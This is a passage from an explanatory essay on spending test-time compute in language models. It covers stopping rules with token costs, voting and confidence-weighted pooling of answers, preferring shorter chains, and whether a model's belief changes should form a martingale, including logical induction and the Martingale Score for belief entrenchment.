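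The identity avoids the error of the one-step rule because it covers all the remaining steps. A model might abandon a decent answer to test another, so that *S* falls from 60% to 45% at the next checkpoint but reaches 80% at the end. Under the one-step rule, the model would stop to avoid the 15-point drop. The gap between the current and final values of *S* is +20 points, so continuing is better.

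But the gap compares only stopping now with reasoning to the end. If *S* rose from 60% to 80% and then fell to 55%, the gap would be −5 points, which favours stopping now over finishing. The best plan would be to continue to the next checkpoint and stop there. Finding such plans requires working backwards from the last checkpoint. The value at each checkpoint is the larger of *S*(*t*) and the expected value at the next checkpoint minus a penalty for the reasoning needed to reach it.

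### Adding a price for tokens

If the model's remaining reasoning will take *K* tokens and each token costs *λ*, measured in the same units as accuracy, then continuing to the end beats stopping when

*F*(*t*) − *S*(*t*) > *λ* × E[*K*].

For the chain whose current answer is 25% likely to be right, suppose a correct answer is worth 40 cents to the user, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the model needs another 4,000 tokens on average to finish. The table gives the expected value of each choice, minus the cost of any further tokens.

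| Price per million tokens | Cost of finishing | Stop now | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 4 cents | 10 cents | 16 cents |
| $25 | 10 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| $50 | 20 cents | 10 cents | 0 cents |

At $50 per million tokens, the user should stop, even though finishing would double the chance of a correct answer. The other chain's current answer is 75% likely to be right, and finishing the chain would lower accuracy, so the user should stop even if tokens are free.

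The value of a correct answer matters as much as the price. For a historian who would pay $100 to get the building right, 25 points of accuracy are worth $25, and letting the model finish is the better choice at every price in the table. Two people can therefore ask the same model the same question, correctly choose different budgets and get different answers.

### Estimating the value in language models

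Outside an experiment, a system has to estimate these quantities without an answer key, which is difficult. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor to detect when answers were getting worse, but using it did no better than letting the chains finish. Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by making the estimates during training, when they have the answers.

In *To Think or Not to Think*, Zhengdong He, Yunfan Zhou and colleagues (2026) first compared longer and shorter attempts by three small Qwen3 models at the same mathematics questions. Accuracy hardly varied with length on questions the models almost always got right or almost always got wrong. On questions they got right between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked at around the average length of the correct attempts and was lower for much shorter or much longer ones. This is roughly what the value of computation predicts, since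 more thinking is wasted when the model already has the right answer or can't find it.

They also tried penalizing length at a fixed rate. Each answer scored 1 point if correct, minus the fraction of the maximum length it used. This penalty is steep, because a correct answer of maximum length scores no higher than an instant wrong guess. With Qwen3-4B, answers at first got shorter without losing accuracy, but later grew longer again, mainly because the wrong ones did. The researchers suspect that the penalty had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution.

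Their own method estimates whether length helps on each question. During training, the model attempts a question several times. The method sorts the attempts by length and compares the accuracy of the longer and shorter halves. The reward for that question then favours length if the longer half is more accurate, brevity if the shorter half is, and neither if they tie. Compared with the same training without a length term, this raised accuracy by up to 4 percentage points on problems from a 2026 student mathematics tournament. Qwen3-4B also used 37% fewer tokens on average than it had before training.

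These are good results for such a crude estimate. Comparing attempts at a single question removes the differences in difficulty that distort comparisons across questions, but a long attempt may still be long because the model was already stuck. The estimate is also noisy. If a model makes eight attempts at a question, each with a 50% chance of success whatever its length, the longer and shorter halves will tie only 27% of the time. In the other 73%, the reward will push the model towards longer or shorter answers purely by chance. The pushes in each direction are equally likely and should largely cancel out over many questions.

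The method estimates whether longer reasoning helps, but not by how much, and its reward doesn't penalize token use. If a model always answers a question correctly, whether it uses 500 tokens or 5,000, the two halves tie and both lengths get the same reward, even though the extra 4,500 tokens are a waste when judged by the value of computation.

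## The view that answers from different budgets should be pooled

On the pooling view, a historian who has answers from both a short run and a long one should treat each as noisy evidence, like two letter-writers' differing accounts of a meeting. One answer may be more reliable, but the other can still strengthen or weaken the case. How much weight it should get depends partly on whether the two runs tend to produce the same mistakes.

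### A short and a long answer to a yes-or-no question

Suppose the historian asks many questions like "Did this meeting take place?", and the model answers 70% of them correctly in short runs and 85% in long runs.

If the errors are independent, both runs are right on 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5% of questions and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.15 = 4.5%. They therefore agree on 64% of questions, and the answer they agree on is right 59.5/64, or 93%, of the time. They disagree on the other 36%. Only the long run is right on 0.3 × 0.85 = 25.5% of all questions, which is 25.5/36, or 71%, of the disagreements.

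The short answer could also be just a noisy copy of the long one. If it matches the long answer 79% of the time, whether or not the long answer is right, short runs are still right 70% of the time. But the long answer is now right 85% of the time whether or not the short answer agrees with it, so the short answer adds no information once the historian knows the long one.

A third possibility is that the short run fails on every question that defeats the long run, and on some easier ones as well.

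| How the errors are related | Long answer right when the two agree | Long answer right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 93% | 71% |
| Short answer is a noisy copy | 85% | 85% |
| Short run fails wherever the long run does | 82% | 100% |

The historian may have time to check a few answers in an archive. If the errors are independent, the historian should check the answers on which the short and long runs disagree. If the short runs are a noisy copy of the long run, they don't help the historian choose, and running them wasted compute. In the last case, the historian should check the answers on which the runs agree, because the long run is never wrong when they disagree. The two accuracy figures are the same in all three cases, so only a question-by-question comparison can distinguish them.

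When a long answer and a single short answer disagree, the long one is more likely to be right in every row, but several short answers might outweigh it. If three short runs all contradict the long one and all four make independent errors, the short runs are right 69% of the time. If the three short runs always make the same mistakes, they provide no more evidence than one run, and the long answer is right 71% of the time.

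### Voting among independent chains

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang et al., 2022) introduced self-consistency, the best-known way to pool a model's answers. The model writes several chains of thought for the same question, choosing tokens with some randomness, and the method selects the most common final answer. Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct chains can differ in their steps but reach the same answer, while incorrect chains are less likely to do so.

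On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single chain made by taking the most likely token at each step. Voting over 40 chains per question raised this to 74.4%. On a set of commonsense questions the gain was much smaller, from 79.0% to 80.7%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the chain. On GSM8K this scored 74.1%, no better than counting votes equally, because the model gave good and bad chains about the same probability.

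The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if each independent chain has more than a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, a vote among enough chains is almost certain to be right. Even a 30% chance can be enough if the wrong answers are scattered. For example, if the other 70% of chains split evenly among seven wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 10% of the vote.

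A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all the chains that get it wrong agree with each other. Wang and colleagues asked a smaller model, UL2-20B, whether a coin was heads up after a series of flips. It was right 50.4% of the time with one chain and 50.5% with a vote of forty. On a task that required joining the last letters of words, it scored zero both ways, since voting can't select an answer that no chain gives.

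Voting among only a few answers also helps less than one might expect. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, point out that a vote between two answers can't improve on the first, because they either agree or tie. They tested five low-cost models and counted the cost of every call. On 292 sets of three answers to competition mathematics problems, voting chose a correct answer 182 times. Asking the model to read all three and pick one succeeded 186 times, but voting cost 12–21% less.

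Pooling a weaker model's answers can also cost more and score lower than taking one answer from a stronger model. In the same tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.7% on mathematics with one answer and 86.7% when it wrote three and chose among them, at $0.176 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.0% with one answer, at $0.103 per problem.

### Errors that the runs share

Pooling removes errors that vary from run to run but leaves errors that the runs share. Runs of one model have a lot in common, including its training data.

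This is easiest to see with a number. Suppose the historian asks when an undated letter was written, and the model's guesses scatter with a standard deviation of six years around a date three years too late. The expected squared error of the average of *n* guesses is

3² + 6²/*n*.

A single guess is typically off by 6.7 years, and the average of nine guesses by 3.6. The typical error never falls below three years, however many guesses the historian averages.

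The same thing happens with votes. If short runs independently have a 70% chance of being right on every yes-or-no question, a majority vote of seven runs is right 87% of the time, which beats the 85% of a single long run. But 70% could also be an average of 80% on most questions and 30% on the hardest fifth. A vote of seven is then right about 80% of the time, and a thousand votes would do no better. On the hardest fifth, voting lowers accuracy from 30% for one run to 13% for a vote of seven.

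The ZIP code on the historian's letter could easily be this kind of problem. If seven in ten runs overlook it and name the same building, adding runs to the vote only makes that building more certain to win. The answer from the runs that mention the ZIP code should still prevail, but a vote counts only the runs' conclusions and ignores their reasons.

### Weighting answers by confidence

A vote can take into account how confident the model is in each answer. *CGES* (Confidence-Guided Early Stopping; Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also uses confidence to decide when to stop running the model. Each run supplies an answer and a confidence *c*, which the method calculates from the token probabilities or gets from a separate scoring model. With *K* candidate answers, the method multiplies the score of the run's answer by *c* and every other candidate's score by (1 − *c*)/(*K* − 1). It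 then rescales the scores to add up to one, and stops when the highest score passes a threshold.

For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as the witness calculation. Two answers with 70% and 85% confidence give the leading answer a score of 93% if they agree and 71% if they don't. With a threshold of 90%, the method would stop if they agreed and ask again if they didn't.

An early abstract of *CGES* reported that the method cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 4.9 with almost no loss of accuracy. The revised paper, which covers five benchmarks and two small open models, reports 6.7 calls and a loss of 0.4 percentage points. School arithmetic needed only 2.4 calls, but GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, needed 12.4. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond still fell by 2.1 points because the confidence scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Fewer calls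 may not mean a faster answer, since sixteen votes can run at the same time, while CGES has to process each answer before it either stops or makes another call.

Aghazadeh and colleagues proved that a correct answer in the minority can still win if the model is sufficiently more confident when it is right. They also proved that if some wrong answer gets more confidence-weighted support on average, the right answer's score goes to zero as runs accumulate. For example, a model might be right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question and always report 80% confidence. After ten typical runs, six wrong and four right, the method gives the wrong answer a score of 94%, and more runs raise that score further.

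### Giving more weight to shorter chains

If every run uses the same settings, a chain's length may indicate how reliable it is. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, generated 20 chains per question with four open models and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. On three mathematics competitions, Nvidia's LN-Super-49B scored 63.4% with its shortest chains, 47.7% with random ones and 28.9% with its longest. The 34.5-point gap between shortest and longest was the largest they found. The 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% with its shortest chains and 78.2% with random ones, but its shortest chains had no advantage on GPQA Diamond.

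Hassid and colleagues turned this into a voting rule that starts several chains, stops them all when three have finished, and takes the majority answer from those three. At an average of about 100,000 tokens per question, the rule beat an ordinary vote by around 4 points with DeepSeek-R1.

These results don't justify choosing a lower effort level. In the short chains the model happened to find a direct route, while in the long ones it changed direction more often. Harder questions still took up to 2.9 times as many tokens as easy ones, and on the hardest third of GPQA Diamond the correct chains of three models were slightly longer than the incorrect ones.

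*First Finish Search* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tests the simplest version of the idea, which is to start four chains and return the first answer to arrive. With DeepSeek-R1 on the 2024 AIME problems, this method scored 86.7%, compared with 83.3% for a vote and 75.0% for a single chain, and used 26% fewer tokens than the vote. With DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, it scored 23.3%, compared with 40.0% for the vote.

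Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty later found that the rule fails for some reasoning models too. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), they compared eight models, using eight chains per question. With Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME problems, the first chain to finish was right 40.0% of the time and the vote was right 90.0% of the time. On hard problems, 45% of that model's longer chains were correct, compared with only 22% of its shorter ones. The researchers suspect that differences in reinforcement learning explain why only some models do better with short chains.

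Even for DeepSeek-R1, the ranking differed between the two papers. On fifteen of the 2025 AIME problems, the first chain to finish scored 93.3% to the vote's 80.0% in the first paper, but 73.3% to the vote's 86.7% in the second. With so few problems, each gap is a difference of only two answers. The second paper recommends voting over as many chains as possible when compute is plentiful, whatever the model, and this seems the safer default for anyone who hasn't tested their own model.

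### One long chain or several short ones

Pooling competes with the long run for the same tokens. Iacobacci and colleagues concluded from their December 2025 comparison that voting and self-reflection use compute better than a larger thinking budget does. In self-reflection, the model criticises its own answer and then revises it. They also tested a method that gives three answers back to the model and asks it to combine them into one. These are the scores for a total thinking budget of 24,000 tokens, with averages over three small models and both years of AIME problems:

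| Method | Qwen3-8B, 2024 | Qwen3-8B, 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long chain | 66.7% | 60.0% | 52.2% |
| Vote of three chains | 63.3% | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| One round of self-reflection | 60.0% | 66.7% | 51.1% |
| Three chains, then a summary | 80.0% | 73.3% | 58.3% |

At this budget there is little reason to use voting and even less to use self-reflection. The summary did best, perhaps because a model that reads all three answers can pick a well-argued one even when the other two agree against it. Some of its lead over voting may be an artefact, since the vote-counting program could misread an answer in an unexpected format.

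Yang and colleagues give a formula that helps explain why self-reflection is unreliable. If a share *p* of first answers are right, and revision corrects a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *d* of the right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*.

If revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones, it raises accuracy only when fewer than 80% of the first answers are right.

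Other comparisons of long chains with voting have had mixed results. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that splitting a budget across parallel chains worked better than using "Wait" to make mid-sized models continue. *L1* (2025), which trained a model to reason for a requested length, found that voting was almost always worse than longer chains at equal token budgets. The two results may be compatible, because a model trained to use a longer budget probably uses it better than one made to continue when it was ready to stop. In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports about 49% accuracy for repeated checking and refinement, compared with 45% for parallel attempts, each with 160,000 tokens. Running several refined chains in parallel did better than either.

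Whether pooling helps also depends on the structure of the task. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved that for some problems about networks, one long chain of thought has an exponential advantage over a vote among short ones. For example, to find out whether two stations on a large railway map are connected, a model has to follow the lines. If it stops halfway it can only guess, and voting among such guesses doesn't supply the missing steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found something similar in long tasks that a model carries out step by step. Voting among answers given without thinking helped Gemma3 12B slightly, but far less than spending the same number of tokens on a chain of thought.

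Voting therefore seems most useful when a short chain can reach the answer but often contains an error. In code generation, where many problems are of this kind, *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight attempts without reasoning to one attempt with it. The scores differed by at most 1.3 points on each of three benchmarks.

### Several answers from one chain

A single chain can also produce several answers, either because the model keeps revising or because an experimenter forces an answer at intervals. Each answer depends on the text before it, so these answers should not be counted as independent votes.

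In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer the same question up to eight times in a row, with earlier answers in view. Independent attempts did better than the same number of successive ones, and taking a majority vote over the successive answers didn't close the gap. When models could see earlier solutions, they thought much less and often repeated themselves. On one AIME problem whose answer was 735, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions used nearly the same words and the same faulty shortcut to reach 147, so a vote would count that mistake twice.

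The comparison is slightly unfair to successive answers, because Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions rather than tokens. But it still shows that eight successive answers contain much less independent evidence than eight separate runs.

Another problem with forced answers is that the early ones come from unfinished reasoning. Suppose the forced answer is a building at a chain's first three checkpoints, but after the ZIP code comes up in the chain, the answer at the last two is that the meeting never happened. The building wins the vote three to two, although the chain already contains the reason to reject it. Zhou and colleagues tested a vote over checkpoints on chains they had set aside. The vote scored 71.8% with their 1.5-billion-parameter model and 65.0% with the 7-billion-parameter model, while letting the chains finish scored 77.3% and 77.5%. The vote also used more tokens,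 because it required generating all the forced answers.

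## The view that a change of mind should not be predictable

Suppose a historian asks a model how likely it is that the meeting mentioned in a letter took place, and does this for several hundred letters, once at low effort and once at high effort. For the letters where the low-effort answer was about 80%, the high-effort answers averaged 65%. The next time the model answers 80% at low effort, the historian can guess that a high-effort run would lower it. If the high-effort answers can be trusted, the historian should use 65% right away.

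The same advice applies to the reasoner. People can expect to change their minds, but if they can foresee the direction, they have a reason to revise their opinion now. A reasoner whose opinions drift in a foreseeable direction therefore seems to have a fault somewhere. An observer can look for this drift without knowing the right answers, which would suit the historian, who doesn't have them.

### Expecting to change without knowing which way

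A detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them that Miss Scarlet is the murderer should already believe it today. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use this example to explain a general rule. If *P*(*A*) is a reasoner's present probability for a claim *A*, and *P*′(*A*) is the probability it will have later, then

*P*(*A*) = E[*P*′(*A*)].

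This rule is the martingale property of beliefs. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst illustrates the rule with a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 70% of the time. Someone about to watch one toss gives heads a probability of 60%. Heads would lower their confidence that the coin is fair from 50% to 41.7%, and tails would raise it to 62.5%. Their expected confidence after the toss is 0.6 × 41.7% + 0.4 × 62.5%, or 50%, the same as before it.

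The rule concerns the average change, so the most likely change can still be predictable. A historian who is 90% sure of a claim about a building might have an eight in nine chance of becoming 95% sure and a one in nine chance of falling to 50%, which averages 90%. A model that usually becomes more confident as it thinks may therefore be reasoning well, and a test for drift needs many questions to estimate the average change.

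In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger condition, which he called the reflection principle:

*P*(*A* given that *P*′(*A*) = *x*) = *x*.

Someone who satisfies the reflection principle would adopt their later opinion at once if they could learn what it would be. Averaging over all the possible values of that later opinion, *x*, gives the martingale property, though some writers, including Dorst, use the two names interchangeably.

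The principle applies only to someone who regards the coming change of mind as learning. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a worm into his brain, which will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner can foresee his later opinions but has no reason to adopt them now.

### Good's theorem

In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide to action than one based on less. I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short proof that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers the expected value of the choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back through Leonard Savage's 1954 work to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

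In one of Hosiasson's examples, a photographer is deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that will work only in fine weather. Suppose the photographer gains $100 from the trip if the weather is fine and loses $60 if it rains, and that fine weather and rain are equally likely. A free forecast is right 80% of the time in either kind of weather, so fine weather with a dry forecast and rain with a wet forecast each have a probability of 40%, and the other two combinations each have a probability of 10%. The table shows how much each forecast contributes to the expected value of each choice.

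| | Dry forecast | Wet forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.4 × $100 − 0.1 × $60 = $34 | 0.1 × $100 − 0.4 × $60 = −$14 | $20 |
| Stay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Better choice for each forecast | $34 | $0 | $34 |

Without the forecast, the photographer has to choose one row, and the better row is worth $20. With it, the photographer can take the better entry in each column, for a total of $34. This can't be worse than choosing a row, because the choice that was best beforehand is still available after every forecast. In symbols, if *g*(*k*, *j*) is what result *k* contributes to the value of choice *j*, then

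Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*k*, *j*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*k*, *j*).

The two sides are equal only if a single choice is best after every possible result.

Skyrms points out that the proof assumes the photographer expects to revise the probabilities correctly and then pick the better option. It also assumes that looking does not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up.

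He also extends the theorem to cases in which someone makes no new observation but thinks about a subject for longer. If the thinker's present opinions satisfy a version of the reflection principle, extra thinking that uses no resources never lowers the expected value of a decision.

This result does not establish the first view, that the longer computation should overrule the shorter, because it assumes that the later opinion deserves trust, which is the point in dispute for a language model. If the historian has reason to think that long runs tend to explain away good evidence, the assumption fails and the result gives no reason to prefer the longer run's answer.

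### Why thinking is not ordinary evidence

When the historian opens a second archive box, the new letters are evidence in the usual sense, but a model that thinks for longer about the first letter gets no new information about the world. Standard probability theory handles new evidence well but does not account for longer thinking about the same evidence.

Garrabrant and colleagues use the 87,653rd digit of π to explain the difficulty. Suppose this digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, because every statement implies every logical truth. If one claim implies another, the laws of probability require the second to be at least as probable as the first. A perfect Bayesian reasoner must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

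An ideal reasoner of this kind already knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, so thinking could never change its mind. It would trivially satisfy the martingale property on mathematical questions, because it would be certain of the right answer from the start. If such a reasoner knew when ZIP codes began and had the letter in front of it, it would see immediately that the date is wrong.

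Good recognised this problem by 1950, and later wrote of "evolving" or "dynamic" probabilities, which change through thought alone. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed applying the usual requirement only once the reasoner has proved that one claim implies the other. This lets a person be unsure about a digit of π they haven't finished calculating, but it doesn't settle how unsure they should be, or whether they could predict which way their opinion will move.

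### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues answered both questions with a theory they call logical induction. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%. Prices change each day while a separate program slowly proves theorems. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trading strategy can exploit, meaning roughly that none can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The researchers proved that such reasoners exist and gave an algorithm for one, though it is far too slow to use.

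If a trader could tell that the prices of certain shares were about to rise, the trader could buy today and sell later. If such opportunities kept coming, the profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually stop moving in ways that an efficient strategy could foresee. Write *Pₙ* for its probabilities on day *n*, *Eₙ* for its expectations on that day, and *f*(*n*) for some later day. For any efficiently generated sequence of statements *φ*₁, *φ*₂ and so on,

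*Pₙ*(*φₙ*) − *Eₙ*[*P*_*f*(*n*)(*φₙ*)] → 0 as *n* grows.

The reasoner's present probability approaches its own estimate of its later one. This is the martingale property for a reasoner that learns by computing.

The result doesn't by itself mean that the reasoner trusts its later opinions. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, describes a reasoner that gives a statement a probability of 50% and expects to work out later whether it is true. The reasoner also expects that it will then assign 0% if the statement is true and 100% if it is false. Its expected later probability is still 50%, so it passes the martingale test even though it expects its later opinion to be completely wrong.

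Another theorem, called self-trust, rules this out. Very roughly, if a logical inductor learns that it will later consider a statement more than 95% likely, it already considers the statement at least 95% likely. The rule has to allow for statements about the reasoner itself, such as "The reasoner will later give this statement a probability below 50%." If the reasoner learns that the probability will be 50% or more, it has learned that the statement is false. The exact theorem avoids this paradox by giving the reasoner slightly imprecise information about its later probabilities.

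These theorems show that a limited reasoner can, in principle, have sensible expectations about what it will believe after more thought. But they hold only in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that the known bounds on the rate of convergence are poor. A single foreseeable price rise earns a trader a limited profit, which the definition permits. A logical inductor would even remain one if its prices on the first million days were replaced with nonsense. The theory therefore gives almost no guidance on how a model's answer after 2,000 tokens should relate to its answer after 20,000. The algorithm also doesn't choose what to think about, which is most of what a model has to do on a fixed budget.

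### Which probability should not drift

Useful thinking should predictably improve a model's answers, which seems to conflict with the martingale property. Someone can expect a model to do better after an hour than after a minute without thinking it irrational.

The view that a change of mind should not be predictable is consistent with a predictable rise in a model's highest probability. Suppose a model gives each of four options on a multiple-choice question 25%. More thinking will raise one option to 80% and lower the other three to about 6.7% each, and each option is equally likely to be the one that rises. Each option's expected later probability is then 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 6.7%, or about 25%, so its expected change is zero. But the highest of the four probabilities is certain to rise from 25% to 80%.

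The martingale property applies to the probability of a fixed claim, such as "the answer is B" or "the meeting took place". It doesn't apply to the stop-now probability, which is the probability that the answer the model would give now is right, because that answer changes as the model thinks. The stop-now probability should normally rise if the thinking helps.

The finish probability concerns the answer the model will eventually give, which is a fixed outcome, though still unknown. Zhou and colleagues proved that the finish probability is a martingale for any fixed way of continuing the chain. An exact forecast already accounts for everything the remaining reasoning might do, so its next change averages zero. For the model in the example, the finish probability is 80% at the start and the stop-now probability is 25%. The difference is the value of continuing, as in the stopping identity.

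A level finish probability therefore doesn't show that further reasoning is harmless. Zhou and colleagues also note that a prediction can be free of drift and still be useless. For example, a model that always gives each option 25% satisfies the martingale property because it never learns anything.

### The Martingale Score

A measure by Zhonghao He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tests language models for one particular kind of drift. They wanted to know whether models argue themselves further into the opinion they started with, which they call belief entrenchment. For many yes-or-no questions, they recorded a model's earlier probability *b* and the later change Δ*b*, and fitted the line

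Δ*b* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*b* + error.

The score is the slope *β*₁, which should be close to zero if changes of opinion are unpredictable. If the score is 0.1 and the model starts at 30% on one question and 80% on another, its change on the second will be 5 points more positive on average, because the starting points differ by 50 points. The published scores describe single steps of reasoning. If the slope stayed at 0.1 for five steps, a gap of 20 points between two opinions would grow to about 32.

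Some questions asked about future events and came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, an internet forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The rest asked the model to decide whether to accept a paper for a machine-learning conference, given its abstract and reviews. He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with three kinds of prompt: one with no special instructions, one telling the model to be critical of its own opinions, and one telling it to argue only for what it already believed.

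The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations in which the models reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.103 on the forum questions, 0.086 on the conference papers and 0.037 on the forecasts. All three negative scores came from paper decisions by models that had been told to argue only for their existing opinion, which is odd, since that instruction should have had the opposite effect. Models told to be critical averaged 0.072, barely better than the 0.075 for models without special instructions.

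Having two copies of a model debate each other reduced entrenchment overall. None of the eighteen debate scores on forecasts differed significantly from zero, but these scores seem noisier, so a real effect would be harder to detect.

For the forecasting questions, He and colleagues could compare the Martingale Score with accuracy, which they measured using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Combinations of model and instructions with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to forecast worse. Those with Martingale Scores near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, while those with Martingale Scores around 0.04 had Brier scores slightly above it. He and colleagues treat this as evidence that entrenchment harms accuracy. But the models and instructions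 they compared may differ in other ways, even though they adjusted for several. They say they did not demonstrate the same link for conference papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

These results mostly concern an older kind of model. He and colleagues say they did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, which now include most leading systems. DeepSeek-R1, the one well-known example they tested, was significantly less entrenched than the rest. Its training may be the reason, but one model isn't enough to tell.

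### What a positive score can mean

A positive score shows that the model's earlier and later opinions are inconsistent, but either could be wrong. The model's reasoning may have made it overconfident, or it may have been too cautious at first.

Suppose a model's first forecasts are all either 60% or 40%, and thinking moves every 60% to 80% and every 40% to 20%. The changes are +20 and −20 points, a difference of 40, and the starting points differ by 20, so the score is 40/20 = 2. This is far larger than any score in the study, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Whether the thinking helped depends on how often the favoured outcome happens.

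| How often the favoured outcome happens | Brier score before thinking | Brier score after thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 60% of the time | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Thinking rightly strengthened the underconfident early forecasts in the first row, but it made the accurate early forecasts in the second row overconfident. The Martingale Score is 2 in both rows, so we need the outcomes to distinguish them.

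The link with worse forecasts suggests that the second row describes at least some of the models. But He and colleagues found that, on average, changes of opinion in their tests brought the models slightly closer to the truth. A model can become more accurate by thinking and still be more entrenched than it should be.

A score near zero also doesn't rule out a fault. If every high-effort answer is 15 points lower than the low-effort one, the slope is zero because the change doesn't depend on the starting opinion. The drift appears in the other coefficient, *β*₀. The historian whose answers of 80% tend to fall to 65% should therefore check the average change as well as the slope.

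A further doubt concerns how He and colleagues measured opinions. They had another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimate after each step how likely the claim was, rather than using the models' own stated probabilities. This judge received all the steps at once and was told to rate each one using only the text up to that point. If the conclusion influenced its early ratings, they would lean towards the later ones, which could produce a positive score even for a reasoner with no drift. Two human raters agreed fairly well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but they did the same task, so they could have made the same mistake. Giving the judge one step at a time would prevent it.

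The cause of the drift matters less to a user who has past questions with known outcomes. If events that the model rates at 60% after brief thinking happen 80% of the time, the user can read 60% as 80%. This captures the predictable part of the change without the longer run, but it misses whatever the model would have found about the particular question by thinking longer.

### Whether predictable change can be rational

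Dorst argues that even a rational person can sometimes foresee how their opinion will move. His example is Nathan, who has no political opinions but is about to form some. Nathan thinks there is a 50% chance that abortion is wrong and a 50% chance that guns increase safety, and he sees no connection between the two claims. He therefore thinks there is a 50% chance that the claims are both true or both false.

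Nathan also knows that most people who become politically engaged end up accepting both claims or rejecting both. Suppose he thinks there is at least a 40% chance that he will become 70% confident that both are true, and at least a 40% chance that he will become 70% confident that both are false. In either case, he will be at least 70% confident that the claims are either both true or both false. His expected later confidence in this is then at least 0.8 × 70%, or 56%, which is higher than his present 50%.

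An obvious reply is that Nathan should treat the claims as connected from the start. If one party turns out to be right about abortion, it may be more likely to be right about guns. Dorst answers with a more general argument, which uses covariance, a measure of how strongly two claims go together in someone's opinion. If Nathan's beliefs are a martingale, then

present covariance = expected later covariance + covariance of his two later opinions.

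Dorst assumes that Nathan doesn't expect the later covariance to be lower than the present one. He also assumes that Nathan expects his later opinions on the two claims to move together, which makes the last term positive. The right-hand side is then larger than the left, so Nathan's beliefs can't be a martingale.

The first assumption is weaker than it looks. When someone becomes certain about two claims, the covariance between them falls to zero, however closely connected they seemed before. If Nathan starts with a positive covariance and expects to become more confident, he should expect it to shrink, so he could still satisfy the martingale property. The argument does seem to apply to people who see no connection between the claims, as Nathan did at first.

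Dorst's broader case rests on higher-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what opinion one's evidence supports. He reports a proof that people who meet the usual standards of rationality, including valuing free information, will violate the martingale property if and only if they are rationally uncertain in this way. If so, a person could have good reason to welcome more thought and still predict its average effect on their opinion.

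A model reasoning on a small budget is probably in a similar position. It may have the letter and all the relevant facts about postal history but not have worked out what they imply. Dorst's argument means that drift alone isn't proof of bad reasoning, though it doesn't show that any particular model's drift is rational.

### Opinions that drift and then settle

The drift can also be temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Each model wrote one letter per line, with its earlier answers in context. Because only a few letters were possible, the researchers could calculate the exact probability of each one at every step instead of using another model as a judge.

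On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities changed substantially over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The early drift violates the martingale property. The later levelling is expected if the property holds, but doesn't prove that it does. The drift was much smaller when Kim and colleagues began with five of the model's ordinary, independent answers already in the prompt.

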